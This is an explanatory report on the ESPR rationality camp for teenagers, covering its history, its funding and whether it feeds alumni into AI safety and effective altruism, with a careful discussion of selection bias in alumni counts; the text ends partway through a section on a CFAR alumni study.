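# Where alumni of the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) went, and whether the camp feeds AI safety and effective altruism

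## What ESPR is and how a summer camp could lead to a career in AI safety

The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) is a free residential summer camp in England for mathematically talented students aged 16 to 19. It lasts ten days and is open to applicants from any country. The camp teaches applied rationality, which ESPR's *FAQ* describes as "how to work things out and make good decisions". Students take classes in subjects such as probability, game theory, cryptography and artificial intelligence, and spend much of the remaining time talking to one another. FABRIC, a nonprofit in Prague, runs the camp.

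ESPR grew out of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who study how to reason better and meet largely through the discussion site LessWrong. Many rationalists took an early interest in AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Their community overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and many effective altruists also work on risks from AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, began funding the camp in 2016, partly in the hope that some students would end up working on such problems. That hope depends on the feeder claim, which is that ESPR causes people to enter AI safety or EA who would otherwise have entered later or not at all.

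### Who attends

A typical camp has about 30 students and a dozen staff. Tuition, meals and lodging are free, and students can apply for travel scholarships. Many are travelling abroad alone for the first time, so a staff member meets every minor at the airport. Past participants include International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists, web entrepreneurs and student researchers, according to *European Summer Program on Rationality*, an entry on the EA Forum, the EA movement's main discussion site.

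Admission for 2026 had three stages, according to *Application process 2026* from PAIR, a sister camp that shares its application form with ESPR. Applicants first completed a task and answered some open-ended questions. The organisers then gave a fraction of them about two more hours of tasks, and held online interviews with those who did well. Applicants could use a large language model if they disclosed which one and how, though the organisers doubted that one would give interesting answers.

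It is hard to know how well such a process picks students. Owen Shen attended the camp in 2016, handled part of admissions for 2017, and reviewed the 2017 camp in *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem*. Shen thought the interviews were good at screening out weak candidates but much worse at predicting who would thrive. Shen also suspected that advertising had already done a lot of the filtering by determining which teenagers heard of the camp.

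### What happens there

In ESPR's published example of a day, breakfast at nine is also a meeting for complaints and logistics. The first class teaches Bayes' rule, a formula for calculating how much new evidence should change a belief, and applies it to medical tests. (If 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of being ill.) The next class, "What's stopping you", is about why talented people seldom set ambitious goals and carry them out. The one after that is about resisting manipulative rhetoric, with car salespeople among the examples. After lunch, the students go for a walk and try to notice things they cannot explain, such as a stain on a wall. They then have a class on misleading statistics. From five o'clock they run their own sessions, which might be on Go, swing dancing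 or a theorem in mathematical logic. The day ends with short talks, star gazing and "Midnight Mathematics".

All classes are optional. Alumni consistently tell the organisers that classes "aren't the point", and tend to mention the other participants and the atmosphere instead. Students control the agenda on the last day. One year, participants persuaded the scientist Stephen Wolfram to give an online talk.

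No class on the example day deals with AI safety. The wider programme does cover it, though how much seems to vary. ESPR (2021) listed AI safety among its topics, and its past speakers included Shahar Avin, who studies existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). For 2026, ESPR listed "AI evaluation", the testing of AI systems, alongside mathematical logic and argumentation.

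AI safety enters the camp more through its staff than through its timetable. Of the eleven people ESPR lists as camp lead, director or instructors, at least four work on making AI safe or beneficial. Jan Kulveit, the executive director, leads a research group at Charles University in Prague on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human interests. Neel Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which tries to work out what goes on inside neural networks. Tomáš Gavenčiak studies value learning, and Anna Gajdová helps run an interdisciplinary research programme on beneficial AI. Their colleagues include a former astronaut instructor and a family therapist.

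### From EuroSPARC to FABRIC

ESPR was modeled on the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a two-week American camp whose students, Open Philanthropy noted, often rank near the top in national or international mathematics competitions. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques in workshops, had helped run SPARC for three years when it decided to pilot a European version, called EuroSPARC. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* describes a plan for an eight-day camp in the summer of 2016, with ten instructors and roughly 20 students.

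CFAR renamed the camp ESPR in 2017, moved it to Britain and extended it to two weeks. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality European Summer Program on Rationality* gave the intended size as about 40 students, but the percentages in Shen's post-mortem imply that 30 to 35 came. The students heard about machine learning, cognitive psychology, effective altruism and cryptocurrencies, learned some salsa, and went out into London to persuade companies to do them favours. The format was much the same a year later. *ESPR 2018 Applications Are Open!* (2018) listed two weeks on subjects from the programming language Haskell to global health.

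In 2019 Kulveit became director and operations moved to a new legal entity in Prague. Open Philanthropy made a new grant that year and described the camp as recently independent of CFAR. The team received more money in 2022 and began to run several camps a year. In 2023 it grouped them all under the name FABRIC. *ASPR and WARP*, which advertised the team's first Asian camp, therefore describes the team as "formerly known as ESPR". The dates below come from FABRIC and cover 2024 to 2026.

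| Camp | Ages | Subject | When and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) | 16–19 | Applied rationality | Oxford, August 2024; Somerset, 21–31 August 2025; Somerset, 26 July–5 August 2026 |
| Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR) | 16–21 | AI, cognition and minds | Somerset, each summer from 2024 to 2026 |
| Asian Spring Programme on Rationality (ASPR) | 16–19 | Applied rationality | Taoyuan, Taiwan, February 2024 and February 2025 |
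| Wandering Applied Rationality Program (WARP) | 16–19 | Applied rationality, jointly with SPARC | Oxford, March 2024 |

ESPR was still running in 2025 and 2026. The organisers count the 2026 camp as the ninth. If that count is right, ESPR has missed at least one summer. A grant from Carina Initiatives now keeps the programmes free.

PAIR is the sister camp closest to AI safety. It began in the summer of 2023 as "an experimental spin on the ESPR camp", in the words of its *FAQs*. Applicants need enough basic programming to write a binary search from scratch. According to PAIR's *Curriculum*, students learn how GPTs and their transformer architecture work, compare these systems with theories of the human brain, and cover some ethical and safety questions. The organisers hope alumni will be able to follow current research and come up with their own ideas.

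This family of camps makes it harder to count where ESPR alumni went. The organisers count almost 400 alumni of FABRIC and ESPR together, as one shared community, so that figure is too large a denominator for ESPR alone. A safety researcher who attended only PAIR would also be weak evidence about ESPR, because PAIR recruits people who already want to study AI. The great majority of alumni are at university or younger. Someone who attended at 17 in 2023 turned 20 in 2026 and may not choose a field for years.

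### How a camp could lead to a career

The simplest route begins when a student first hears of a problem. A 17-year-old who is good at mathematics may know about careers in finance, software and academic research, but not that people are paid to study how AI systems fail. One talk can change that, and in 2017 two guest speakers covered effective altruism and existential risk. However, the amount students hear about these topics varies by year. In *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup*, Nuño Sempere, who attended ESPR and came back as a junior counsellor (a former participant who helps to run the camp), quotes another returning student. That student credited the camp with introducing people to EA ideas, but remembered hearing more about existential risk and choosing between causes the year before.

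Friendships from the camp may matter more than its talks, because an idea heard only once is easy to drop. The organisers' *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* attributes "a lot of the juice" of the camp to the company of peers and older people who want to understand the world. Friends from camp can keep each other interested in a subject for years by arguing about it, sharing papers or applying for the same internship. Shen thought location was a large obstacle to deeper involvement, since many students in 2017 came from places without a strong EA or rationalist community. For them, a group chat with camp friends might be the only such community they had access to.

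Students also meet people who already work on AI safety. During ten days in the same house as an alignment researcher, a student can ask what the job involves, what to study first and whether a particular idea is any good. The student Sempere quotes believed that talking to instructors had led many participants to seriously consider options they would not have considered before, such as founding a startup or working on AI alignment. This is one student's impression of what others thought, and considering an option does not mean pursuing it, but it does describe a way the camp could lead to a career in AI safety.

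Some participants return as staff. Several from 2016 were counsellors in 2017, and one current instructor attended in 2016 and was on the staff every year until 2021. A returning counsellor hears the ideas again, has to explain them to younger students, and works beside older staff who may later write a reference or offer a job. Counsellors are a poor sample of participants in general, because those who return are mostly the ones who liked the camp best.

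The last step is referral to something more specialised. ESPR participants can apply to PAIR in a later year. Open Philanthropy made its 2022 grant partly to fund a London residency for alumni, and FABRIC still counts support for its alumni community among its main activities. Staff connections include Kulveit's research group and a summer fellowship on intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems, which Gajdová helped to run, according to PAIR's staff biographies. A recommendation from a staff member could help a student move from general interest to a first research project. The number of students who have taken this route is unknown.

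### Why a destination is not an effect

Each of these routes is plausible, and a former participant who now works in AI safety may have taken any of them, or none. Suppose 30 students attend a camp and six of them work in AI safety ten years later. AI safety is then the destination of those six, meaning what they went on to do, whether or not the camp had any part in it.

Now suppose that someone could run the same ten years again without the camp. Four of the six had been reading about AI risk since they were 15, and they end up in the same jobs at the same age. The fifth also gets there, but three years later. The sixth becomes an actuary. The counterfactual effect of the camp is the difference between the two histories, which here comes to one additional person in the field and three extra years of work from another. (If the camp had put somebody off AI safety who would otherwise have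 gone into it, that person would count on the other side.)

Nobody can watch the second history, so it is tempting to compare the students with other people instead. Say that 30 of their schoolmates, who never applied, produce no safety researchers at all. Six against none looks like an effect of six. But five of the 30 campers would have entered the field without the camp, so the gap divides like this:

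6 − 0 = (6 − 5) + (5 − 0)

The first bracket is the effect of the camp. The second is the effect of selection, since the organisers chose students who were already more likely than their schoolmates to reach that destination. In this example, selection accounts for five-sixths of the difference.

ESPR could easily select students who were already more likely than their peers to go into AI safety. It looks for mathematical talent, and mathematically talented students are more likely to go into technical research of any kind. It also advertises on LessWrong, where the 2026 announcement invited every interested reader of the right age to apply. A teenager who reads LessWrong has probably come across AI risk there, and so arrives at the camp with prior exposure to rationalist or effective altruist ideas.

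The camp could still influence students who already knew these ideas. Shen knew them before attending in 2016 and still credits the camp with "roping me in deeper". For such students, any effect may be on how early or how far they get involved, which a list of job titles cannot show. A fairer test would compare attendees with equally keen and able applicants who did not get a place, and the fairest would use a lottery to decide who attends. Sempere looked into such a randomised trial for ESPR and found that, with 20 to 30 students a year, it would take several years to gather enough participants.

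## Why funders and some staff hoped ESPR would bring people into the field, and who objected

Without a randomised trial, people who believed the feeder claim had to argue from what they knew about recruitment in general. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris made the case most fully in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020). Effective altruists had tried to reach secondary-school students before, with poor results, and many had become pessimistic about teenagers. Shlegeris instead blamed the earlier projects' methods, which were short talks or videos for students selected for little besides age, and expected the same methods to fail at a university. ESPR and SPARC selected for talent and kept students together long enough to make friends. Shlegeris wrote that "a decent number" of their alumni had gone on to "direct work in top cause areas", meaning jobs on the problems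 effective altruists consider most important.

Shlegeris gave no count and conceded that cause and effect are hard to establish. Most of these alumni had probably attended SPARC, since the oldest participants from the first ESPR were only about 23 in 2020.

Part of the argument for recruiting teenagers was that they have more free time than adults, fewer organisations compete for their attention, and they have not yet chosen a degree. At a workshop for people fairly new to this kind of work, Shlegeris asked who had heard of EA before turning 18, and about two-thirds raised their hands. But teenagers take longer to become useful. If work on these problems loses 10% of its value with each year of delay, recruiting someone four years younger is worth about 66% as much (0.9⁴). Recruiting teenagers would have to cost about a third less to make up for that, which Shlegeris thought plausible.

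### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Several of these points came from Claire Zabel, who took over Open Philanthropy's grants for this kind of community-building in 2019 and investigated that year's grant to ESPR. The essay is therefore a good guide to the funder's thinking, but not an independent opinion.

Open Philanthropy announced seven grants that paid for ESPR, totaling about $8.2 million. The team also ran sister camps from 2022, so ESPR's share is unknown.

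| Year | Amount | Recipient | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $120,000 | CFAR | Pilot camp, within a larger grant meant to bring talented people into EA causes |
| 2017 | $340,000 over two years | CFAR | Pointing students towards problems the funder considered important |
| 2019 | $510,000 over two years | ESPR | Growing the community that works on global catastrophic risks |
| 2022 | $4,715,000 | ESPR | The same, with an alumni residency in London |
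| Early 2024 | $500,000 over two years | FABRIC | The same, through free camps |
| February 2024 | $1,436,000 over two years | FABRIC | The same, as general support |
| Later in 2024 | $582,000 | FABRIC | An "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations |

Open Philanthropy explained its funding at length only for the pilot. It thought CFAR's management fell below its usual standard, but gave CFAR $1,035,000 in all because it believed CFAR had already attracted talented people to work on risks from AI and other EA causes. It gave three examples. CFAR's workshops seemed to have played a significant role in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. A summer fellowship had recruited researchers for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The founder of Wave, a money-transfer startup, called CFAR influential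 in the company's success.

None of these examples was a camp for teenagers. SPARC was the closest precedent, but Open Philanthropy did not mention where SPARC's students had gone. After evaluating MIRI, Open Philanthropy also put a substantially lower value on one of its examples, recruiting researchers for MIRI.

Open Philanthropy then listed questions to follow up. It wanted to know whether EuroSPARC had attracted a good group of students, whether they had enjoyed it, and whether SPARC's instructors thought it had gone well. Its questions about careers were about CFAR as a whole. It asked how many alumni had changed their plans because of CFAR, and whether groups working on AI risk had hired anyone influenced by CFAR's programmes. Its announcements of later ESPR grants don't include answers to any of these questions. Shen did give a figure on enjoyment for the following year, when 72%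 of participants rated how glad they were to have come at nine or ten out of ten.

The later announcements are only a few sentences long. In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected ESPR to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact". In 2019 and 2022 the only reason it gave was the area of its work that the grant belonged to. The 2022 grant was nearly five times as large as all the earlier grants combined. None of these announcements cites evidence about what alumni had done, although by 2022 the first participants were between 22 and 25, old enough for some of them to have started work.

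Open Philanthropy's call for proposals, *Programs that engage with promising young people*, explains the hope behind such grants much more clearly. Open Philanthropy wants programmes that find unusually gifted people aged 15 to 25, introduce them to EA, rationality or catastrophic risks, and let them meet people who already work on those risks. It names ESPR and SPARC as examples it had funded. The careers it hopes participants will pursue include AI alignment research, work on the dangers of synthetic biology, and senior posts in national security. SPARC, the model for ESPR, received money on similar grounds. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* describes a belief that SPARC could encourage students to pursue ideas related to EA and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a leading moral priority.

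Zabel's *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022) gives a general reason why the largest grant came with so little explanation. The team had come to believe that its past grants were mostly recruiting promising people at a reasonable rate, partly because unpublished analysis showed that enough people doing work its advisers valued had credited the projects it funded, sometimes unprompted. Further evaluation seemed unlikely to change many decisions, so the team spent less time on it and more on creating new things to fund. Zabel also regretted asking grantees for too much information and not pushing harder for promising bets when evidence was sparse.

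That policy makes sense for a funder with more money than staff time, but it gives outsiders little evidence to check. Zabel did not name ESPR, and Open Philanthropy may have had private evidence about the camp, good or bad. Zabel also expected the team to do more with high-school students and linked to Shlegeris's essay, which Zabel had helped shape.

It is unclear whether the London residency took place. FABRIC's list of events does not include one, but the list begins in 2024, so a residency could have run earlier.

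Open Philanthropy's support ended soon afterwards. In early 2024 it made two grants, announced in *FABRIC rationality camp programs* and *FABRIC general support*, that were each meant to last two years. But later that year it made an exit grant, announced in *FABRIC general support 2024* (2024), without giving a reason. It also gave SPARC an exit grant of $180,000, according to *SPARC general support*.

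One possible explanation is a decision by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy gave away. Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, because it had stretched itself too thin. It added that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It named no camps, so the connection is a guess. If the guess is right, ESPR lost its main funder because Good Ventures dropped a whole category of projects, which doesn't show that Open Philanthropy had found the camp ineffective. ESPR continued and now gets money from Carina Initiatives.

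### What the 2020 survey adds

The best published support for reaching teenagers comes from a survey Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020. Eli Rose, who worked on these grants with Zabel, summarised it in *Introduction & Takeaways*. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, most of whom did longtermist work or were interested in it, and 217 replied. It asked about their life stories, what had helped or hindered them, and when they first came across ideas from EA or related communities such as rationalism.

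The median respondent had been 20 at the time, and 27% had been 18 or younger. On average, respondents said the best age would have been about 16. Many wished they had known about EA before university because it would have changed what they studied. Only five wished they had been older, and three of them had encountered the ideas by 18.

These answers support one part of the feeder claim, that some people would otherwise join later. If respondents are right about themselves, a good introduction at 16 might have brought them in about four years earlier. The other part, that some people would otherwise never join, needs different evidence, because nearly everyone in the survey had already joined. Rose also cautioned that respondents may want to look like ideal effective altruists who were always sympathetic, or may project their present beliefs onto their younger selves. Even so, Rose became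 more hopeful about high-school outreach.

The choice of respondents limits what the survey can show. Open Philanthropy invited people whose careers it or its advisers considered especially valuable, and some of those advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about. Rose acknowledged that the data came mostly from success stories. A teenager who went to a camp, disliked the ideas and chose an unrelated career had almost no chance of being invited.

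The larger EA Survey, which did not require an invitation, gives less reason to reach people early. Readers commenting on Shlegeris's essay reported that the survey's most engaged respondents had first heard of EA at a median age of 22. In the 2019 data, average engagement peaked among people who had joined at 20, and those who had joined at 17 were about as engaged as those who had joined at 22 or 23. These figures only compare groups, and engagement is a rough measure of useful work, but a large advantage from early contact ought to show up in such data.

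Neither survey isolates the effect of a summer camp. Rose asked about 34 possible influences, including organisations, books and discussion groups, but published only the ten highest scorers on each measure, partly to avoid embarrassing the rest, so it is unknown whether ESPR or SPARC was among the 34. Rose mentions neither camp when discussing the results, but puts CFAR in a second tier of important influences and credits CFAR's main workshops and its support for MIRI's programmes.

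Respondents could also name influences before they saw the list, and Rose found that the list omitted none that had mattered to many of them. So if the camps were not on the list, few respondents can have named them, and if they were, they did not rank among the strongest influences. This is modest evidence against a large role for SPARC, but hardly any evidence against one for ESPR, because the survey came too early. Respondents typically came to the advisers' attention two to four years after first hearing of the ideas, and in 2020 most ESPR alumni were still students.

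### Objections to recruiting teenagers

Some objections were practical. Peter Hurford, replying to Shlegeris, pointed out that a recruit from high school has about four years of university to lose interest before doing any direct work. He also worried that good students are used to pleasing authority figures, so they might endorse EA enthusiastically and drop it later. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the EA movement, thought there was less to teach a teenager than an adult choosing a cause, because most of the useful advice for teenagers, such as to study a quantitative subject, is already common knowledge.

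Others worried about the students. One former participant, who first attended ESPR at 17 and loved it, still found outreach to school students more ethically questionable than outreach at universities, because teenagers are so impressionable around people they respect. The participant knew others who had bad experiences at the camp, mostly with its rationality side, and said EA "wasn't strongly emphasised". Another commenter, citing an account by CFAR, wrote that ESPR had failed to protect students from someone who later faced credible accusations of serious abuse, and opposed more such outreach until organisers had shown that they had learned from this failure. Shlegeris had mentioned the risk of abuse only briefly, but was uneasy about the rationalist community's effect on some young people and thought it sometimes "really mess[es] people up". Open Philanthropy also warned applicants that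 such programmes could do harm.

The argument about honesty had started earlier, in the comments under Shen's account of the 2017 camp. Shen had originally wanted ESPR to "churn out" people who would work on rationalist and EA problems. By the time Shen wrote the account, Shen had broadened this aim to getting more people to think altruistically, and saw rationality as a "nice-to-have".

That alarmed a commenter who had once helped to run children's holidays for a Christian organisation. The holidays offered activities such as computer programming along with some religious content, and many of the staff thought the real point was to make converts. This had made the commenter uncomfortable, and Shen's plan seemed to them to have the same fault. They argued that students came to ESPR to learn to think more clearly. Staff could hope students would also become more altruistic, but if that was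 the camp's true purpose, it was attracting them under false pretences.

The commenter did not claim that this had happened. The commenter thought more effective altruists would be a good thing, but argued that a camp that could hide an EA recruitment drive could just as easily hide one for the Catholic Church. The commenter also predicted that the tactic would fail, because staff who disliked it would leave, good students would hear about it and stay away, and the camp would attract mainly teenagers who already agreed. Such a camp might have an impressive list of alumni in EA but almost no counterfactual effect.

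Shen replied that the account described one person's hopes. Other staff had wanted a more playful camp where students could explore many ideas and had objected to pushing any agenda. They had not removed EA entirely, as the two guest talks showed, but Shen said the camp had generally done what it advertised. Shen had not tried hard to sell anything and had mostly been busy keeping the camp running.

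The commenter was only partly reassured. They argued that if the camp's honesty had depended on the other staff, a different team could turn it into a recruitment drive within a couple of years, so ESPR should make honesty about its purpose an explicit goal. Shen largely agreed, and ended the exchange more convinced that running ESPR purely for its impact on the world would be a mistake.

The organisers have since described the camp in terms closer to the commenter's position. FABRIC says ESPR's purpose is to help young people understand themselves and the world better, and its summary of the camp mentions neither EA nor careers in AI safety. In 2020, someone familiar with the camp wrote in a comment on Shlegeris's essay that ESPR had changed and was not trying to maximise the number of students it converted to EA.

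Open Philanthropy, meanwhile, kept funding the camp to build a community around catastrophic risks. The two positions are compatible, since a funder can value a side effect that the staff do not pursue. Zabel acknowledged in 2022 that the team sometimes supported a project for different reasons than the people working on it had.

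## Where ESPR participants are known to have gone

Ten years after the first camp, nobody has published a count of what ESPR participants went on to do. The closest thing is a remark by ESPR that alumni are "composing music, founding startups, researching AI, and writing scifi and new theorems". The remark gives no numbers and covers everyone who has attended any of FABRIC's camps. "Researching AI" could also mean making systems more capable rather than safer.

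The Olympiad medallists, web entrepreneurs and student researchers in the EA Forum entry are also weak evidence of where participants went after ESPR, because a teenager can be any of these before attending the camp.

Three former participants, Nuño Sempere, Stag Lynn and Owen Shen, are publicly linked to the camp and have some public record of what they did next. None of them is on record as an AI safety researcher, though Sempere works in a related field.

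### How many alumni there are

Three is a very small share of the people who have attended. If the first of the nine camps took the 20 or so students planned, and the others had the 30 that ESPR gives as usual, the total is:

20 + (8 × 30) = 260

Total attendance could be quite a bit lower, at 180, if each of the nine camps had 20 students, the bottom of the range Sempere gives in *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup*. It could also be slightly higher, at 270, if the 2017 camp had the 40 students that Open Philanthropy expected. Three people are therefore between 1% and 2% of everyone who has attended ESPR.

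The same arithmetic roughly matches the organisers' figure of almost 400 alumni for all their camps, which they gave before the 2026 camps. ESPR had run eight times by then, which gives about 230 alumni. The team had also held three PAIR camps, and FABRIC lists two camps in Taiwan and one that it ran jointly with SPARC. If those six camps had 30 students each, they add 180 people, for a total of 410. The number of alumni would be lower if some students went to more than one camp, as they may have done.

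Only the camps from 2016 to 2018 are old enough that every participant will be at least 24 by the end of 2026. Together, those three camps had about 80 students, just under a third of the estimated total.

### Three people from the first camp

Sempere has the best-documented path. Sempere became a counsellor in 2017, according to Sempere's own CV from about 2019. If that date is right, Sempere must have been a student at the 2016 camp, the only one before then. Sempere then studied mathematics in Madrid and Vienna, took philosophy courses at a Spanish distance-learning university, and taught at ESPR every summer. Sempere's ESPR classes covered probability, calibration (matching how confident you are to how often you turn out to be right) and the case for betting.

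Effective altruist organisations supported some of Sempere's early work. In September 2018 Sempere stayed at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, which housed people working on EA projects, to plan the randomised trial of ESPR. In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, gave Sempere a grant for more work on the trial and for help with a survey of mental health among effective altruists. Sempere's CV also lists marking work by students hoping to compete in Olympiads and exporting a Viennese company's software to Spain.

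Sempere is now head of foresight at Sentinel, according to Reletter, a directory of newsletters. Sentinel searches millions of news items for early signs of global catastrophes and discusses them with a group of forecasters. AI is only one of its subjects. A 2026 Sentinel roundup that Sempere wrote with three others covered a Russian drone hitting a Romanian apartment block, deaths from Ebola, and Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in value. Many effective altruists consider forecasting large risks important, but this work would count as AI safety only under a broad definition.

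Lynn also attended in 2016, then worked on the camp's staff from 2017 to 2021. ESPR still lists him as an instructor and describes him as an independent researcher into "some wacky aspects of human behavior". His biography mentions neither AI nor effective altruism.

Shen wrote the account of the 2017 camp about a year after attending, too early to show a career. But it does show how much work a former participant could take on. Shen interviewed applicants, handled communications, worked out how to get students to the camp, and served as a counsellor.

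The table below lists what is known about each destination. It includes MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, because alumni who want to enter the field might go there next.

| Destination | Named participants | What else is known |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research and organisations | None | Some alumni of FABRIC's camps research AI, but their number and subjects are unknown |
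| Effective altruist groups and organisations | Sempere, through a grant in 2019 | At least one 2017 participant was already involved before the camp |
| Forecasting | Sempere | Nothing |
| Later training programmes such as MATS | None | Nothing |
| University and academic research | Sempere, as a student | Most alumni of FABRIC's camps are at university or younger, and some have proved new theorems |
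| Companies | Sempere, briefly | Some alumni of FABRIC's camps have founded startups |
| Work for the camp | Sempere, Lynn and Shen | Several 2016 participants returned as counsellors in 2017 |

Working for the camp is the only destination all three share, and it is usually a summer commitment rather than a career. *On an RCT for ESPR*, another of Sempere's drafts, describes the camp as run mainly by volunteers, with some instructors coming in to give classes.

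If the table included the instructors, Kulveit and Nanda alone would fill its empty first row. But ESPR identifies only Lynn as a former participant. The others came to teach, so their careers are evidence about whom the students met rather than where the students went.

### Why a longer list could mislead

All three named participants seem to have attended the 2016 camp, and all three came back to help run ESPR. They are about 15% of the 20 or so students planned for that year, and none of the roughly 240 later students are named. This is partly because the first students have had the most time to do something worth writing about. It is probably also because counsellors appear on staff pages or write about how the camp went, while students who never returned as staff do neither.

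Searching for more names would introduce another bias, because alumni who work in AI safety or effective altruism are easier to find. Someone applying for a job in AI safety has a reason to mention ESPR, since people in that field may know the camp and think well of it, while a surgeon or bond trader has little reason to list a summer camp they attended at 17. People who work in AI safety and effective altruism also write a lot about themselves on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where anyone looking for ESPR alumni would search first.

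Even a modest difference in how often people mention the camp can distort the result badly. Suppose that 26 of the 260 alumni, or 10%, work in AI safety. Half of them mention ESPR in a public biography, but only 2% of the other 234 do. A search then finds 13 people in AI safety and about five in everything else. AI safety seems to have attracted 72% of the alumni, about seven times the true share. (These percentages are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.)

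This bias also makes the empty first row of the table slightly informative. If dozens of former participants worked in AI safety and were keen to mention the camp, a few of them should be easy to find. I would not put much weight on this, because people often leave camps out of their biographies. Sempere's CV lists ESPR as a job but doesn't mention attending as a student, and the short biography on Reletter leaves out the camp altogether. An established researcher has even less reason to mention a camp, and some alumni may prefer to keep what they did as minors private.

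### What other programmes publish

Programmes for older people have published more about their alumni, though often with the same problems. ERA, which runs an eight-week fellowship for junior researchers interested in existential risk, has supported more than 200 fellows. Its *Alumni outcomes* names 27 former fellows who work on risks from advanced AI, at employers including the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They make up less than 14% of all fellows, but the real share could be much higher, because ERA presents them as only some of the alumni doing such work. A reader who saw the names without the total might think that every fellow had gone into AI safety.

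Such lists also go out of date. ERA lists one former fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but describes her as working at Microsoft in a longer profile on the same page. In an earlier account of its alumni's careers, ERA wrote that it did not intend this as proof of impact and was carrying out a separate evaluation.

AI Safety Camp went further and commissioned an outside assessment. It is a research programme in which adults, many of them new to the field, work in teams. In 2024 Arb Research, a consultancy, asked former participants what they thought of the programme and what they were doing. One former participant, who now works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took the main findings to be that alumni often liked the programme and that many had stayed in the field, but doubted that Arb had found everyone. The organisers' own records had also left out a grant for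 this person's project until the person told them, so even organisers can lose track of what their alumni have done.

One of the programme's organisers disclosed that the assessment also had a conflict of interest, because the organisers had commissioned it and someone at Arb had taken part in early editions of the programme. The main evaluator had no such connection, but the organiser still advised readers to treat the results with caution. For a later report, the organisers asked Arb to interview their most successful alumni about how the programme had helped them, which could not show how typical those alumni were.

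Gavin Leech, who runs Arb, is now ESPR's camp lead, according to ESPR. Leech stood back from Arb's assessment of the AI Safety Camp, but the conflict of interest would be closer if ESPR hired Arb to assess the camp Leech leads.

ERA and AI Safety Camp are poor guides to what share of ESPR alumni to expect in AI safety, because they recruit adults who already want to work on such risks, while ESPR takes teenagers who may only want to spend ten days with other people who like mathematics. MATS is even less comparable to ESPR. Only about a fifth of its participants in several recent rounds were undergraduates, so most ESPR alumni have probably not reached the stage at which people usually join.

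There is no published figure for how many ESPR alumni have applied to or attended MATS. One of AI Safety Camp's organisers has said that some of that camp's participants later attended MATS, but there is no comparable public statement about ESPR. Personal recommendations were the largest source of applicants in one recent MATS round, but nobody has documented whether any of those recommendations came from ESPR's staff.

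## Whether the camp changed their paths

Some ESPR participants went on to work that effective altruists value, but the camp may have attracted or selected people who would have done so anyway. Nobody has tested this directly. The closest anyone came was a randomised trial that Sempere planned in 2018, which seems never to have taken place.

### What Shen saw at the 2017 camp

The only published estimates of what students got out of a particular camp are Shen's, for 2017. Besides the 72% of participants who were very glad to have come, Shen thought that about 67%, or roughly 20, took something away from the camp, and that about 17%, or roughly six, gained a lot in terms of EA or rationality. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because 20 is 67% of 30 students, while six is 17% of about 35.

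The 72% comes from the students' own ratings. Shen estimated the other two figures from survey answers and first-hand impressions, and wasn't very confident in them. According to the same account, it was "not clear" that participants had got many concrete takeaways.

Most of the six students who gained a lot in EA or rationalist terms had met these ideas before they arrived. If "most" means at least four, the camp had this effect on at most two newcomers. Shen believed the pattern was the same in 2016. However, Shen didn't report how many of the other students had prior exposure, so it's unclear whether students with prior exposure were more likely to gain a lot. Suppose four of the six had it. If ten of 30 students had prior exposure overall, four of those ten gained a lot, compared with two of the 20 newcomers. If 20 had it, the rates were equal.

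A reader asked Shen whether the students with prior exposure would have become involved anyway. Shen's impression was that most would not have become more involved, since few lived near an EA or rationalist community. Shen thought ESPR might even do more for them than for newcomers, because it gave them time to think about the ideas and connected them with others doing the same. Shen was "quite unsure" about this and acknowledged a probable bias towards like-minded students.

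One of the 2017 participants then replied that they had already been involved and would have stayed involved without ESPR. They lived near a good community but didn't think that was the reason. They expected to put significant time and money into EA either way, though they said the camp might lead them to spend more time with other effective altruists and rationalists. They also suggested that Shen survey the other participants about this, but no such survey has appeared.

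Shen said that students who had been far from EA and rationality suddenly becoming very involved would be evidence for admitting more newcomers, but it wasn't clear to Shen that this had happened after either of the first two camps. That counts somewhat against the stronger half of the feeder claim, which is that the camp brings in people who would otherwise never have joined. However, Shen was writing only months after the second camp, and a newcomer might take years to get involved.

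Shen concluded that a camp run for its impact on the world should give more weight to applicants' attitudes and accept somewhat less technical ability from applicants with prior exposure. Selecting this way might well produce more alumni in EA, but it would also make it harder to tell whether the camp was the reason they were there.

### What CFAR found among its own alumni

CFAR, which still ran ESPR at the time, published a much larger study of its alumni in 2017. The study is only indirect evidence about ESPR, because it gives no separate result for the camp's students and CFAR mostly taught adults. But CFAR taught similar material, drew on the same community and faced the same problem of prior exposure.

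CFAR surveyed its alumni in 2016 and again in 2017. Staff then judged from each reply whether the person's current path was high-impact, whether it was substantially better than their old path, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. They counted anyone who met all three conditions as having an "increase in expected impact". Of 894 alumni, 159 (about 18%) met all three.

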